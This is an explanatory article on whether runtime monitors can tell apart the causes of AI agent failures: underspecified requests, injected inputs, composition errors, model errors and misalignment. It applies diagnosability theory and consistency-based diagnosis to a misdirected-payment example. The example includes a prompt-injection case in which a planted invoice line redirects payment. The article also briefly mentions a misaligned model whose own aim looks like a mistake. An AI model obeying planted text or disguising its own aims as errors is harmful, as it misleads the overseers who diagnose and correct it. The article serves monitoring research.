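# Can runtime monitors tell which underlying cause produced an AI agent's failure?

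## What has to be told apart when an AI agent fails?

Diagnosing an AI agent's failure means finding out why the agent did something that its user or operator did not want. The evidence is mostly a record of the run: what the agent read, which programs it called and what they returned. Quite different causes can leave the same record. The agent may have misjudged a clear request, carried out an unclear request in a way the user never intended, or obeyed an instruction that a stranger hid in a document. In each case, the operator may see one wrong action in a list of actions that all appear to have worked. A runtime monitor, which is a program or model that watches an agent while it works, is much more useful if it can identify the cause as well as detect the failure.

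### Agents, traces and monitors

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model plus software that turns some of that text into actions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the decision-maker, which picks an action toward some goal and uses the result to pick the next one. Engineers call the software around the model the harness or scaffold. It passes the user's request to the model, runs the actions the model picks and returns the results to the model. The agent's tools are the programs the harness can run, such as a file reader, a search engine or a payment service.

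Most agents also have memory. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, divide it into the text currently in the model's input (its context) and a longer-term store, usually a database from which the software retrieves passages. Some systems contain several agents. Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, has a lead agent that delegates searches to subagents and combines what they find. An agent is therefore a collection of parts, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Saying that "the agent paid the wrong person" doesn't identify which part went wrong.

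A trace, also called a trajectory or transcript, is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls, results and state changes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of a trajectory as containing the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what the environment returned. Logging software typically stores a trace as spans, one for each operation. In the traces collected for *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a span holds an identifier, the kind of operation, a status, a start time and a duration, and often the input and output.

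The trace should include state changes because the agent's own account of events can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A runtime monitor reports on an agent's run while it is in progress. It reads a view, which is whatever part of the full trace its operator gives it. The monitor may be a few lines of code that count error messages, or a second language model that reads everything the agent writes. Views are often much smaller than traces because traces are long, storage costs money, and the messages contain customers' private data.

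### Detection, localization and isolation

A failure is an outcome that differs from what the user or operator wanted. The fault is the underlying cause, and the origin is the step where it entered the run, which may be many steps earlier. The fault's later visible effects are symptoms. Wang and colleagues give the example of a refund service built from several agents. A policy agent approves a refund and writes its reasons under field names that the refund service does not recognise. The service then rejects the request, and the error is logged under the name of the tool agent that submitted it. The symptom therefore appears at the tool agent, one step after its origin at the policy agent.

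Monitors can attempt three tasks. Detection is deciding whether something went wrong. Localization is identifying the component and step where the fault entered. Isolation is identifying which kind of fault it was. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate problems with separate answers, and Huo and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a run failed, why it failed, and when the failure became inevitable. Other work often uses "root cause" more loosely to mean just the faulty step.

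Even detecting a failure can be hard. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a patient asks an agent to move a medical appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no other slot free. Every tool call can return a success code, so a monitor that watches for error codes would miss the failure.

A monitor can localize a failure to one step without isolating its cause. The same paper describes an agent that handles expense claims, classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it. Only one step classifies the expense, so the failure is easy to locate. But the company's policy may never have settled whether conference excursions count, the receipt may have contained a sentence written to steer the agent, or the model may have misclassified an ordinary receipt under a clear policy. The company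 should rewrite its policy in the first case and look for a fraudster in the second.

"The step where it went wrong" can also mean different things. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the critical failure step, which they define as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. This step can come after the problem's origin. If the user's first message is ambiguous, the agent can still recover by asking what the user meant, so the critical step is the one where it goes ahead without asking.

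Isolating the cause of a failure matters because different causes need different repairs. Ge and colleagues retell an early case from Claude Research. Users complained that the system missed information that was easy to find, and the team could not tell whether the agents were writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or running into tool failures. Each cause would have required work on a different part of the system. The team found the failures after adding tracing to the live service. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also matches remedies to failure types, with retries and fallback tools when a tool breaks and better prompts when the model reasons badly.

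A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than none. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming whichever agent touched the work last (or first) when the defect came in through shared data or an outdated permission, because the repair is then made to a component that behaved correctly given its inputs. The problem is worse for the customer-service agents described in *CARE* (2026), which learn from their own failures. If the system blames the model for a failure caused by a broken tool, it will leave the tool broken and train the model into a bad habit of working around it.

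### Kinds of cause

A request is underspecified when several actions would satisfy its wording but the user wanted only some of them. Anthropic reports an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for coding agents. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic check looks in only one folder, an agent can fail without doing anything wrong. Barke and colleagues have a narrower category, "under-specified user intent", for runs in which the agent could not finish because it lacked information. An agent that guesses and finishes confidently is harder for a monitor to handle, because the missing information never interrupts the run.

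An injected input is text from an untrusted source that the agent treats as an instruction. The attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. The text may be in a web page, an email or a tool's output that the agent reads during its normal work. Wang and colleagues stress that an agent can break security rules in this way without malfunctioning or intending to.

A composition error occurs when each component meets its own specification but the combination does not do what its designers intended. For example, two tools may each work correctly but use different units, date formats or meanings for the same identifier. Testing each component separately will not reveal the error.

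A model error is a wrong choice by the model despite clear and correct instructions and inputs. Examples include misreading a tool's output and inventing a fact that appears nowhere in the inputs. A company may change its rules after the failure, so "correct" has to mean correct under the instructions the model had at the time, which is how *CARE* defines it. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between faults in the execution environment and the model's own reasoning errors.

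Misalignment is another possible cause. A misaligned model may have understood the request but acted on an aim of its own, and the resulting action can look exactly like a mistake or an unlucky guess.

These definitions depend heavily on the second half of "model error". In almost every agent failure, the model made the last decision before the harm, so blaming the model is nearly always partly correct. A more capable model would have noticed that the request was ambiguous, or ignored the planted instruction. Researchers handle this overlap differently. Barke and colleagues give the critical step exactly one of nine labels and use a checklist of yes-or-no questions for close calls. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also has nine categories but lets a reviewer name a primary cause and contributing ones. It leaves some episodes contested, such as one in which two source systems have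 conflicting records of whether a parcel was ever shipped. Using one label per failure makes failures easy to count, but a list of contributing causes is often more useful for repair because more than one thing may be worth fixing.

### One wrong payment, four causes

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Pay Alice's invoice." The assistant has three tools. One looks up a name in the address book and returns a payee number, one opens the invoice file, and one sends money to the payee whose number the assistant supplies. The assistant uses all three in that order, and the money goes to payee 4417, who is not the person the user meant. Four different causes could explain this failure.

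| Case | What happened | Where the fault entered | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (underspecification) | The address book holds two Alices, and the assistant picks 4417, the one the user did not mean | The user's request | Have the assistant ask which Alice before it pays |
| I (injected input) | The invoice file contains a line ordering payment to 4417, and the assistant obeys it | The invoice file, at the moment the assistant read it | Stop text in files from redirecting payments, and find out who planted the line |
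| C (composition error) | The contact tool returns 4417 for the right Alice, but the payment tool uses a different numbering, in which 4417 is someone else | The handover between the two tools | Give both tools one numbering, or translate between them |
| M (model error) | There is one Alice, the invoice is clean and the numbers agree, but the model enters 4417, another payee's number | The model's choice when it wrote the payment call | Improve the model or its prompt, or check the number against the lookup before paying |

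Each of these repairs does little for the other cases, with the partial exception of the check in case M, which would also stop the payment in case I if the address book had returned the right number. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends testing whether an agent asks questions like "which Alice?" when a prompt is underspecified, but in case C there is only one Alice, so asking would not help. A better model would not help in case C either, because the model faithfully passed on the number it received, which was the right one according to the contact tool. In the refund example above, the mismatched fields made the refund service reject the request. Case C is worse because 4417 is a valid number on both sides, so no tool rejects it.

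Now consider what an ordinary log would hold. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what a record of a tool call should contain. The name of the operation is compulsory, the tool's name is recommended, and an error type appears if the call failed. The arguments that the agent passed to the tool and the result it got back are both optional extras that somebody has to switch on. The sample record in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, for an agent checking the weather in Paris, duly lists the weather tool's name, type and call number but no mention of Paris. With these defaults, the log of the payment looks like this:

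| Call | Operation | Tool | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | execute_tool | find_contact | none |
| 2 | execute_tool | read_invoice | none |
| 3 | execute_tool | send_payment | none |

This view is the same in cases U, I, C and M. It would also be the same if the payment had gone to the right person, so a monitor with only this view could not detect the failure, let alone isolate the fault. Alice would have to report that she had not received her money.

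OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists model names, token counts (roughly, the length of the text going in and out) and durations among the metadata that remains when content is left out by default. A sentence planted in an invoice would raise the token count a little, but so would an extra line item or a second Alice in the search results. There are sound reasons for leaving content out, including privacy, regulation and the cost of storage, and they apply with some force to a log of people's invoices and bank details.

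Recording the payment tool's arguments would help with detection but not isolation. Someone could see that the money went to 4417, but that number is the same in all four cases. The cases differ in where the number came from, and that information is elsewhere in the trace or outside it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* holds that when the record cannot separate the plausible causes, the correct verdict is "unresolved", and the person writing it should state which missing observation would have settled the matter. *CARE* likewise labels a failure "unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause. Such an answer is an abstention, and it is the only one the three-line log above supports. A different view of the same payment might support a more specific one. For any agent, then, the question is which of the possible causes leave different records in a given view.

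## When can no monitor separate two causes?

Control engineers faced this question in heating systems and power plants long before anyone built AI agents. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan defined when an observer who sees only part of what a machine does can identify its faults, and researchers still use their definition. It applies to discrete-event systems, which change from one distinct state to another when events occur, such as a valve closing or a tool call returning.

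### What it takes for a fault to be diagnosable

The theory models the system as a finite-state automaton, which is a finite set of states, including a starting state, with a list of the events that can lead from each state to another. A run is any sequence of events that the automaton allows. The monitor records observable events but not unobservable ones. Faults count as unobservable because diagnosing an observable fault would be trivial (Yin, 2019, *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*).

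A projection turns a run into what the monitor sees by deleting the unobservable events and keeping the others in order. For example, "open valve, valve sticks, start pump" becomes "open valve, start pump". The deletion leaves no gap that the monitor could use as evidence. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe a system that emits a signal at every step except the one at which a fault occurs. An observer who counts steps notices the missing signal, but one who receives only the signals, with the empty step cut out, sees nothing unusual. Similarly, if logging software numbers its entries before filtering them, a monitor can at least tell that some are missing.

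Sampath and colleagues grouped the fault events into types, and a monitor has to identify only the type. They did this partly because the available instruments may not be able to separate some faults, and partly because some faults don't need to be separated. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) describes a heating system with examples of both. The system has a pump, a valve and a controller, with a pressure sensor on the pump and a flow sensor on the valve. When the pump is off, the sensors show no pressure and no flow whether the valve is open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model also has two separate events that can make the valve stick shut. Both leave it in the same state and call for the same repair, so they can share a type.

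The definition is as follows. A system is diagnosable if for every fault type *i* there is a number *n<sub>i</sub>* with a certain property. Take any run *s* that ends in a fault of type *i*, and let it continue with at least *n<sub>i</sub>* further events, *t*. Then every run *w* in the model that has the same projection as the whole sequence *st* must also contain a fault of type *i*. With *L* for the set of all runs and *P* for the projection, this reads:

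$$\forall i\;\exists n_i\;\forall s\;\forall t:\quad |t|\ge n_i \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall w\in L:\; P(w)=P(st)\Rightarrow w\text{ contains a fault of type }i\big)$$

The part about *w* is the most demanding. It covers every run that would have looked the same to the monitor, including those that did not happen, because the monitor cannot distinguish them from the one that did.

The same bound *n<sub>i</sub>* also has to hold for all runs. Bollig gives an example in which a fault always produces a telltale event, but the system may first run normally for any length of time. The misdirected payment to payee 4417 could be like this. If Alice always complains eventually, but there is no limit on how long she takes, then every such payment is discovered, but no fixed bound covers them all, so the system doesn't meet the definition.

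Bollig proves that a single monitor can confirm every fault within *D* steps if and only if it can certify at any time that a healthy run was free of faults up to *D* steps ago. In some systems the monitor can also clear the last *D* steps, but this is not guaranteed. The equivalence does not hold when several monitors each see only part of the system, as they might if every agent in a team had its own. There are systems in which some monitor can always confirm a fault but none can always confirm its absence, and others in which the reverse is true.

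### Why one ambiguous pair is enough

Bollig's notes define a monitor as a function that takes the sequence of observations so far and returns 1 to report a fault and 0 otherwise. It must return 1 once *D* steps have passed since a fault and must never return 1 on a run without faults. The definition doesn't limit how the function computes its answer, so it covers even a language model far more capable than the agent it monitors.

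Suppose the system has a faulty run and a fault-free run whose projections are still identical *D* steps after the fault. The function would have to return 1 on that sequence because of the faulty run and 0 because of the fault-free run, which no function can do. Conversely, Bollig shows that a correct monitor exists if there is no such pair.

The same argument applies when the two runs contain different faults, since the monitor would have to give two answers to one input. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the monitor would choose with the same probabilities in both runs. Abstaining is correct in both runs but leaves the cause unidentified. Causes can therefore be separated in a given view only if it contains no ambiguous pairs, counting "no fault" as a possible cause.

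### The invoice as an automaton

The payment example is small enough to search by hand. The three tool calls are *find*, *read* and *pay*, and *end* is an observable event that repeats for ever once the assistant has finished. Each of the four cases has one fault event at the point where the fault enters the run. An ambiguous request (U) comes before the first call. The assistant's obedience to the planted line (I), the mismatch between the tools' numbering (C) and the model's slip (M) come between *read* and *pay*. Another event, *two matches*, happens when the address book returns two people called Alice. With these events, five kinds of run are possible.

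| Run | All events, in order | View with tool names only | View that also records *two matches* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | find, read, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… |
| U | fault U, find, two matches, read, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… | find, two matches, read, pay, end… |
| I | find, read, fault I, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… |
| C | find, read, fault C, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… |
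| M | find, read, fault M, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… | find, read, pay, end… |

An automaton for these runs needs 15 states: four for the normal run, five for U, and two for each of the other faults, which branch off after *read*.

Sampath and colleagues' own test uses a second automaton, called the diagnoser. Each of its states lists the states the system could be in, given the observations so far, and labels each one with any fault that would have occurred on the way there. If the monitor observes only tool names, the diagnoser for the invoice starts with two possibilities, "no fault yet" and "U". It still has both after *find*. After *read* it has all five, and it keeps all five after *pay* and every later *end*.

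This last loop is an indeterminate cycle, which the system can follow forever both with the fault and without it while the diagnoser never becomes certain. A system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no such cycle. A loop counts as indeterminate only if the system can follow it forever with the fault. Yin points out that a monitor may stay uncertain forever during a healthy run without violating the definition of diagnosability, provided that any actual fault would lead out of the loop.

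A diagnoser can be very large because its states are sets of the system's states. Fifteen states have 32,768 subsets, and each further state doubles the number. This is a bigger problem for an engineer checking the system beforehand than for a running monitor, which needs only the list for the current run. Yin notes that the monitor can update that list after each event in polynomial time, which avoids the exponential growth.

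Searching directly for ambiguous pairs takes less computation when checking beforehand. Jiang and colleagues introduced this method in 2001 as the "twin plant", and Yoo and Lafortune published a similar "verifier" a year later, according to Zhang's *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021). The method runs two copies of the model side by side. The copies must take observable events together, but either can take an unobservable event alone. Any path through the combined machine is therefore a pair of runs with the same sequence of observable events. If the search finds a loop that the copies can enter after one has had a fault of type *i* and the other has not, faults of type *i* are not diagnosable. The combined machine has at most the square of the original number of states, which is 225 for the invoice.

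When only tool names are observable, the search for the pair U and I starts with one copy taking fault U while the other waits. Both then take *find*. The U copy takes *two matches* alone, which is allowed because that event is unobservable. Both take *read*, the other copy takes fault I alone, and both take *pay*. They can then take *end* together forever, so the pair is ambiguous. The five kinds of run make ten pairs, and all ten are ambiguous in the same way.

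If the log also records *two matches*, then after *find* the U copy can continue only with *two matches* and the other copy only with *read*. The copies have no observable event in common, so the path stops there. All four pairs that include U disappear. Fault U becomes diagnosable with a bound of two events, so a monitor could report it before the assistant opened the invoice. The six pairs among the normal run, I, C and M remain.

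Grouping faults into types can help with those six. Suppose that Alice complains straight after every misdirected payment and the log records her complaint. That separates the normal run from the three remaining faults, and leaves only the pairs I–C, I–M and C–M. If the operator puts I, C and M into one type, "the request was clear but the money went astray", the system is diagnosable for two types of fault. The operator would know whether to change how the assistant handles vague requests or to start looking elsewhere. (Deciding which events are worth recording is a problem in its own right.)

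The pair search is fast only relative to the number of states, and each part added to an agent can multiply that number. Ten tools with ten states each can have ten billion combined states. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the input is a list of components instead of one combined automaton. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem.

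### Where agents depart from the theory

The theory requires a correct model of the system, but nobody has an automaton that lists everything a language model might do. An engineer can still write a rough one, which Bollig calls a gray-box model. If it allows runs that could never happen, the search may find ambiguous pairs that never occur in practice. A model that leaves out real runs is more dangerous, because the search may then miss an ambiguous pair and certify the system as diagnosable when it is not.

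The table above has this defect because it contains no run in which the address book holds two Alices and the assistant happens to pick the right one. The view of that run would be "find, two matches, read, pay", exactly as in U. Once the run is included, recording *two matches* still shows that the request was ambiguous, but no longer shows that anything went wrong. To know that, the operator also needs Alice's complaint.

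Another assumption is a fixed list of faults. A benchmark can supply one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, injected ten types of runtime fault into five multi-agent systems and collected 275 traces with known answers. But there is no agreed list for agents in general. Ge and colleagues observe that published methods for locating faults target different kinds of fault and use different reference labels, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. A monitor with a closed list will also mislabel any run whose fault isn't on the list, either as one of the listed faults or as normal.

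A fault may also lie dormant. The numbering mismatch in case C has no effect until the assistant pays somebody, so even a thousand runs without a payment contain no evidence about whether the mismatch exists. Sampath and colleagues allow for this with a weaker condition, I-diagnosability, which requires a diagnosis only if the fault is followed by an "indicator" event, such as a command to open a stuck valve.

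Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, measured the effect in a simulated agent that sets hotel prices. They divided the agent's pricing policy into 24 parts and tested it at three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations. Their monitor received only summary statistics, and it assessed a part only if the agent had used that part often enough. The monitor abstained in 17 of the 72 combinations because the agent had used the part too rarely. One more combination failed the same check on fresh data.

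Zhu and Chang then planted faults that shifted some of the prices by one step. How often the agent met the altered situations predicted detection better than how many situations the fault had altered, with 29% lower prediction error (negative log-likelihood). The experiment used one simulated system with artificial faults, and it tested whether a monitor notices a change without trying to confirm where the change came from. Still, a monitor that reports "no fault found" without checking whether the agent used the relevant part gives false reassurance.

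The classical theory also assumes that the system never halts and never goes through an endless series of unobservable events. Sampath and colleagues say their approach suits failures that do not necessarily stop the machine. Agent runs can break both assumptions, because they end and because a tool might retry an internal operation forever without logging it. According to Zhang's review, Cassez and Tripakis removed both assumptions in 2008. The older twin plant matched two copies of the system on their observable events only, so it could miss a fault followed by endless unobservable events. Cassez and Tripakis's version also tracks which copy takes each unobservable event. Zhang uses a simplified form of it, which tests for non-diagnosability by looking for a loop, reached after the fault, in which the faulty copy keeps moving. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems*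 (Zhang and Giua, 2019) also drops both assumptions when testing whether an observer can determine a system's state, and outlines how to do the same for diagnosability.

Removing the assumption about halting does not by itself make the definition suitable for runs that end. If no run lasts longer than 20 events, a bound of 21 satisfies the definition trivially, because no run continues for that long after a fault. Every such system would therefore count as diagnosable. The repeating *end* event in the invoice model prevents this. With it, the definition tests whether the finished record is enough to identify the cause, which is what an investigator wants to know.

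A monitor meant to prevent harm has less time. In the invoice model, the faults I, C and M occur immediately before *pay*, with no observable event in between, so until the payment the monitor has observed the same events as in a normal run. An alarm early enough to stop these payments would also go off before every correct payment. Diagnosability with a bound of one or two events is therefore not enough to prevent the loss, because the first observable event after the fault is the payment.

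Yin describes a stricter property for such cases, prognosability, which requires an alarm before every fault and no false alarms. This is too strict for model errors, because after *read* the assistant may still pay the right person, so no observation at that point can establish that the fault will occur. It would help more to have the software record the assistant's proposed payment and wait for a check before sending it, which places an observable event between the fault and the harm.

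Logs also lose entries. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (Dong, Yin and Li, 2022) extends the pair search to sensors that drop or garble readings. The engineer states in a logical formula how the sensors can misbehave, for instance that a failed sensor never recovers or that at most three readings in a row go missing. The test determines whether a monitor could identify every fault under those conditions. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of operators in the formula.

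In the invoice example, the *two matches* event occurs once per run, so if the log may drop even one entry, a run of type U can look normal again. One condition that Dong and colleagues consider is that a reading with infinitely many chances to appear will eventually appear. This is reasonable for a thermometer, but it doesn't help with an event that happens only once.

Operators often remove log entries to protect privacy. Computer scientists call a system opaque if an observer can never be sure that some secret event has occurred, and Bollig describes opacity as the dual of diagnosability. Ambiguous pairs keep the secret hidden. An operator who strips the names and numbers from a payment log deliberately creates such pairs, and some may be pairs of causes that the operator later wants to tell apart.

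### When the causes differ only in their odds

The theory described so far treats each run as either possible or impossible. With language models, most runs are possible, but some are much more likely than others. In 2005, David Thorsley and Demosthenis Teneketzis adapted the theory to systems whose events have known probabilities and gave two weaker definitions.

A-diagnosability, as restated in Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia's *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, still requires the monitor to be certain of the fault, but allows a few runs to go undiagnosed. The probability that the monitor is still unsure must fall towards zero as the run goes on. Suppose a faulty component has a one in ten chance at each step of sending an error message that a healthy one never sends. No fixed delay guarantees detection, so the system fails the 1995 definition.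 But it is A-diagnosable, because the chance of having seen no message after *n* steps is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls towards zero and is below 1% after 44 steps.

AA-diagnosability also drops the requirement of certainty. The monitor only needs to reach any chosen level of confidence below 100%, with a probability that approaches one as it observes more steps. Suppose a healthy component sends a warning in 10% of its steps and a faulty one in 30%. Either could produce any sequence of warnings, so the monitor can never be certain which it is observing. But over thousands of steps, the frequency of warnings leaves hardly any doubt.

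These definitions are less strict, but they can be harder to test. Chen and Kumar (2013), in *Polynomial Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, note that the tests from 2005 took exponential time, and that the one for AA-diagnosability could confirm the property but not rule it out. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrects Chen and Kumar's own algorithms and gives a complete condition for AA-diagnosability. It also proves that A-diagnosability is PSPACE-hard to check, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* takes a more practical approach, measuring how diagnosable a system is and calculating the mean and spread of the delay before detection.

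For agents, the main difficulty is the delay before detection. Thorsley's *A necessary and sufficient condition for diagnosability of stochastic discrete event systems* describes the aim as detection in finite time with arbitrarily high probability, but finite time can be very long. An agent may have only one opportunity in a whole run to do something revealing, in which case diagnosis depends on how much a monitor can learn from a single observation.

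There is an exact answer for two equally likely causes. Let *p* and *q* be the probability distributions over views that the two causes produce. Whatever its workings, a monitor that always answers divides the possible views into a set *S*, for which it names the first cause, and the rest, for which it names the second. It is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\,p(S)+\tfrac12\,\big(1-q(S)\big)=\tfrac12\,\big(1+p(S)-q(S)\big).$$

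The largest possible value of *p(S)* − *q(S)* is called the total variation distance between *p* and *q*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same view. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + total variation distance) / 2. A distance of 0 gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing at random.

Suppose half of an agent's failed runs are caused by an underspecified request and half by a model error. The agent asked a clarifying question in 30% of the underspecified cases and 10% of the model errors, and the monitor has access only to whether it asked. The total variation distance is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so no monitor with only this information can be right more than 60% of the time. The best one attributes the failure to the request if the agent asked and to the model if it did not. It is right in 30% of the underspecified cases and 90% of the model errors,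 which averages to 60%.

A monitor that may abstain can be more reliable. For example, a monitor that attributes the failure to an underspecified request when the agent asked a question, and abstains otherwise, is right in 75% of the cases it answers, but it answers only one case in five.

More observations would raise the limit. With ten independent observations of this kind, all from runs with the same cause, the best possible accuracy is about 79%. Observations from a single run are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misreads a request at step 2 will probably still misread it at step 12.

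Errors in the monitor's reading lower the limit on its accuracy. Thorsley and colleagues, who were concerned with nuclear facilities, allow for sensors that miss an event or report the wrong one. A language model that labels the steps of a trace is such a sensor. If it detects 80% of the clarifying questions and reports one in 5% of the runs that had none, the rates it reports are 27.5% and 12.5% instead of 30% and 10%, and the best accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%.

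All these figures assume that the two causes are equally common. With a different mix, a monitor can be more accurate yet worse at telling the causes apart, so its accuracy means little unless the mix is also known. If nine out of ten failures are model errors, a monitor that always reports a model error is right 90% of the time and never identifies an underspecified request. Taking the clarifying question into account does not improve on this, because even among the runs in which the agent asked, model errors outnumber underspecified requests by three to one. The best guess is therefore a model error whether or not the agent asked.

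In the invoice example, if the payment is known to have gone astray and the four causes are equally likely, a monitor using the log of tool names can identify the cause 25% of the time. Recording *two matches* raises this to 50%, because the monitor can then always identify U and has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among the other three causes.

### Finding a pair without a model

Most of these results need an automaton or a set of probabilities, which will be rough guesses for a real agent, but the argument from ambiguous pairs needs neither. A tester can plant two different causes in two real runs, reduce each trace to the monitor's view and compare the results. If they are identical, no monitor restricted to that view can identify the cause in both runs. Only changing the view can fix this, because even with a more capable model, a better prompt or more training data, the monitor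 would still receive the same input both times.

Finding no such pair proves much less, since the tester has tried only a few of the vast number of possible runs. It is also the usual outcome when the view contains the agent's full text. Language models rarely word things the same way twice, so two complete traces will almost always differ, even if the cause is the same. These differences help a monitor only if they depend on the cause. Exact pairs are therefore most useful for testing views with little detail, such as lists of tool names or error codes. For more detailed views, a tester has to run the agent many times under each cause and measure how far the views differ on average.

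## How can a diagnoser work back from a trace to possible causes?

The twin-plant test looks for ambiguous pairs before a failure. After a failure, the diagnoser has a single trace and wants to know which causes could have produced it. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a method for this called consistency-based diagnosis, mainly for electronic circuits. The diagnoser compares what happened with a description of how the system should behave, then looks for the smallest sets of faulty parts that would explain the difference.

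### Conflicts and diagnoses

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave the method its general form. It needs a system description (SD), a list of the components that might be faulty, and some observations (OBS). The system description is a set of logical statements about how the parts behave and connect. Each rule about a component applies only while that component is normal. For an adder, the rule would be "if this part is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs". The description doesn't have to include what a broken adder does.

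The diagnoser begins by assuming that every component is normal. If this contradicts the observations, at least one component is faulty. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the observations. A diagnosis is a set of components Δ that removes the contradiction if the diagnoser assumes that those components are abnormal (AB) and all the others are normal:

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c) : c\in\Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c\notin\Delta\}\ \text{is consistent.}$$

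Δ must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it is a diagnosis. Otherwise, the diagnoser could usually blame every component at once.

Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, where a hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Any explanation must be a hitting set because every conflict set includes a faulty component. Conversely, if a set is a hitting set, the remaining components contain no complete conflict set, so they can all be normal.

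de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, use a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. Both adders should output 12, but the first outputs 10. The obvious conflict consists of the first adder and the two multipliers that feed it. The correct output produces a second conflict. If the first adder and the multiplier that only it uses are working, the shared multiplier must have output 4 instead of 6, and the second adder should then have output 10 as well. Values that look right can therefore be evidence about a fault elsewhere.

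### Diagnosing the misdirected payment

Suppose that Alice's invoice is for $90, but the assistant pays $900 to payee 4417, who is not Alice. Assume for simplicity that the payment tool correctly carried out the call it received, which leaves four components that could have caused the failure.

| Component | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|
| K, the contact tool | Returns the payee number of the person named |
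| N, the numbering | Each number means the same person in the contact tool and the payment tool |
| R, the invoice reader | Returns the amount written in the invoice |
| M, the model | Copies the number from the contact tool and the amount from the invoice reader into the payment call |

The numbering is a convention that two programs share. It can still be a component, because de Kleer and Williams allow a component to be anything that the predictions depend on, even a step in an argument. If the numbering were not a component, the diagnoser could not identify case C, in which both tools work but use different numbers.

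There are two symptoms. The money did not reach Alice, and the prediction that it would depends on K, N and M, so {K, N, M} is a conflict. The amount was also wrong, and the prediction of $90 depends on R and M, so {R, M} is another. These two conflicts have three minimal hitting sets:

- {M}: the model got both the payee and the amount wrong.
- {K, R}: the contact tool returned the wrong number and the invoice reader returned the wrong amount.
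- {N, R}: the numbering does not match and the invoice reader returned the wrong amount.

The model writes the payment call, so every prediction about the payment depends on the model. The model therefore belongs to every conflict that comes from the payment alone, and {M} is always one of the diagnoses. This formalizes the earlier point that blaming the model is nearly always partly correct. Only observations from inside the run, such as the number the contact tool returned, can produce a conflict that doesn't include the model.

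The diagnosis {M} also doesn't identify what kind of fault the model had. A planted line ordering a payment of $900 to 4417 would produce both symptoms, and so would two copying mistakes. Reiter allows the engineer to add a list of the ways a component can fail, for instance that an abnormal model has either miscopied a value or obeyed text in a file. The text of the invoice could then help separate cases I and M. But the list has to be complete. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) wrote that one of the field's unsolved problems was that components can fail in ways the program does not hypothesize.

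### Choosing what to check next

De Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement by its expected effect on entropy, which measures how uncertain the diagnoser is. If the diagnoses have probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose the model has a good record while the tools are new and unreliable, so that, ignoring larger combinations of faults, {M} has a probability of 50% and the other two diagnoses have 25% each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. The investigator could check any of three things.

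| What to check | Diagnoses that predict a fault here | Expected entropy afterwards | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount that the invoice reader returned | {K, R} and {N, R} | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bits |
| The number that the contact tool returned | {K, R} | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Whether Alice's number means Alice in the payment tool | {N, R} | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |

The best first check is the amount. If the invoice reader returned $90, only {M} is left. If it returned $900, the reader is faulty, and checking the contact tool's number will distinguish K from N. When every diagnosis predicts a definite result, as here, the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the entropy of the result, so the most useful check is the one whose result is hardest to predict.

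De Kleer and Williams calculate the probability of each diagnosis from a failure rate for each component. If each of the four components failed independently in 1% of runs, {M} would be about 50 times as likely as the other two diagnoses together, and the diagnoser would blame the model almost by default. An operator who relies on this calculation needs separate failure rates for the model and the tools.

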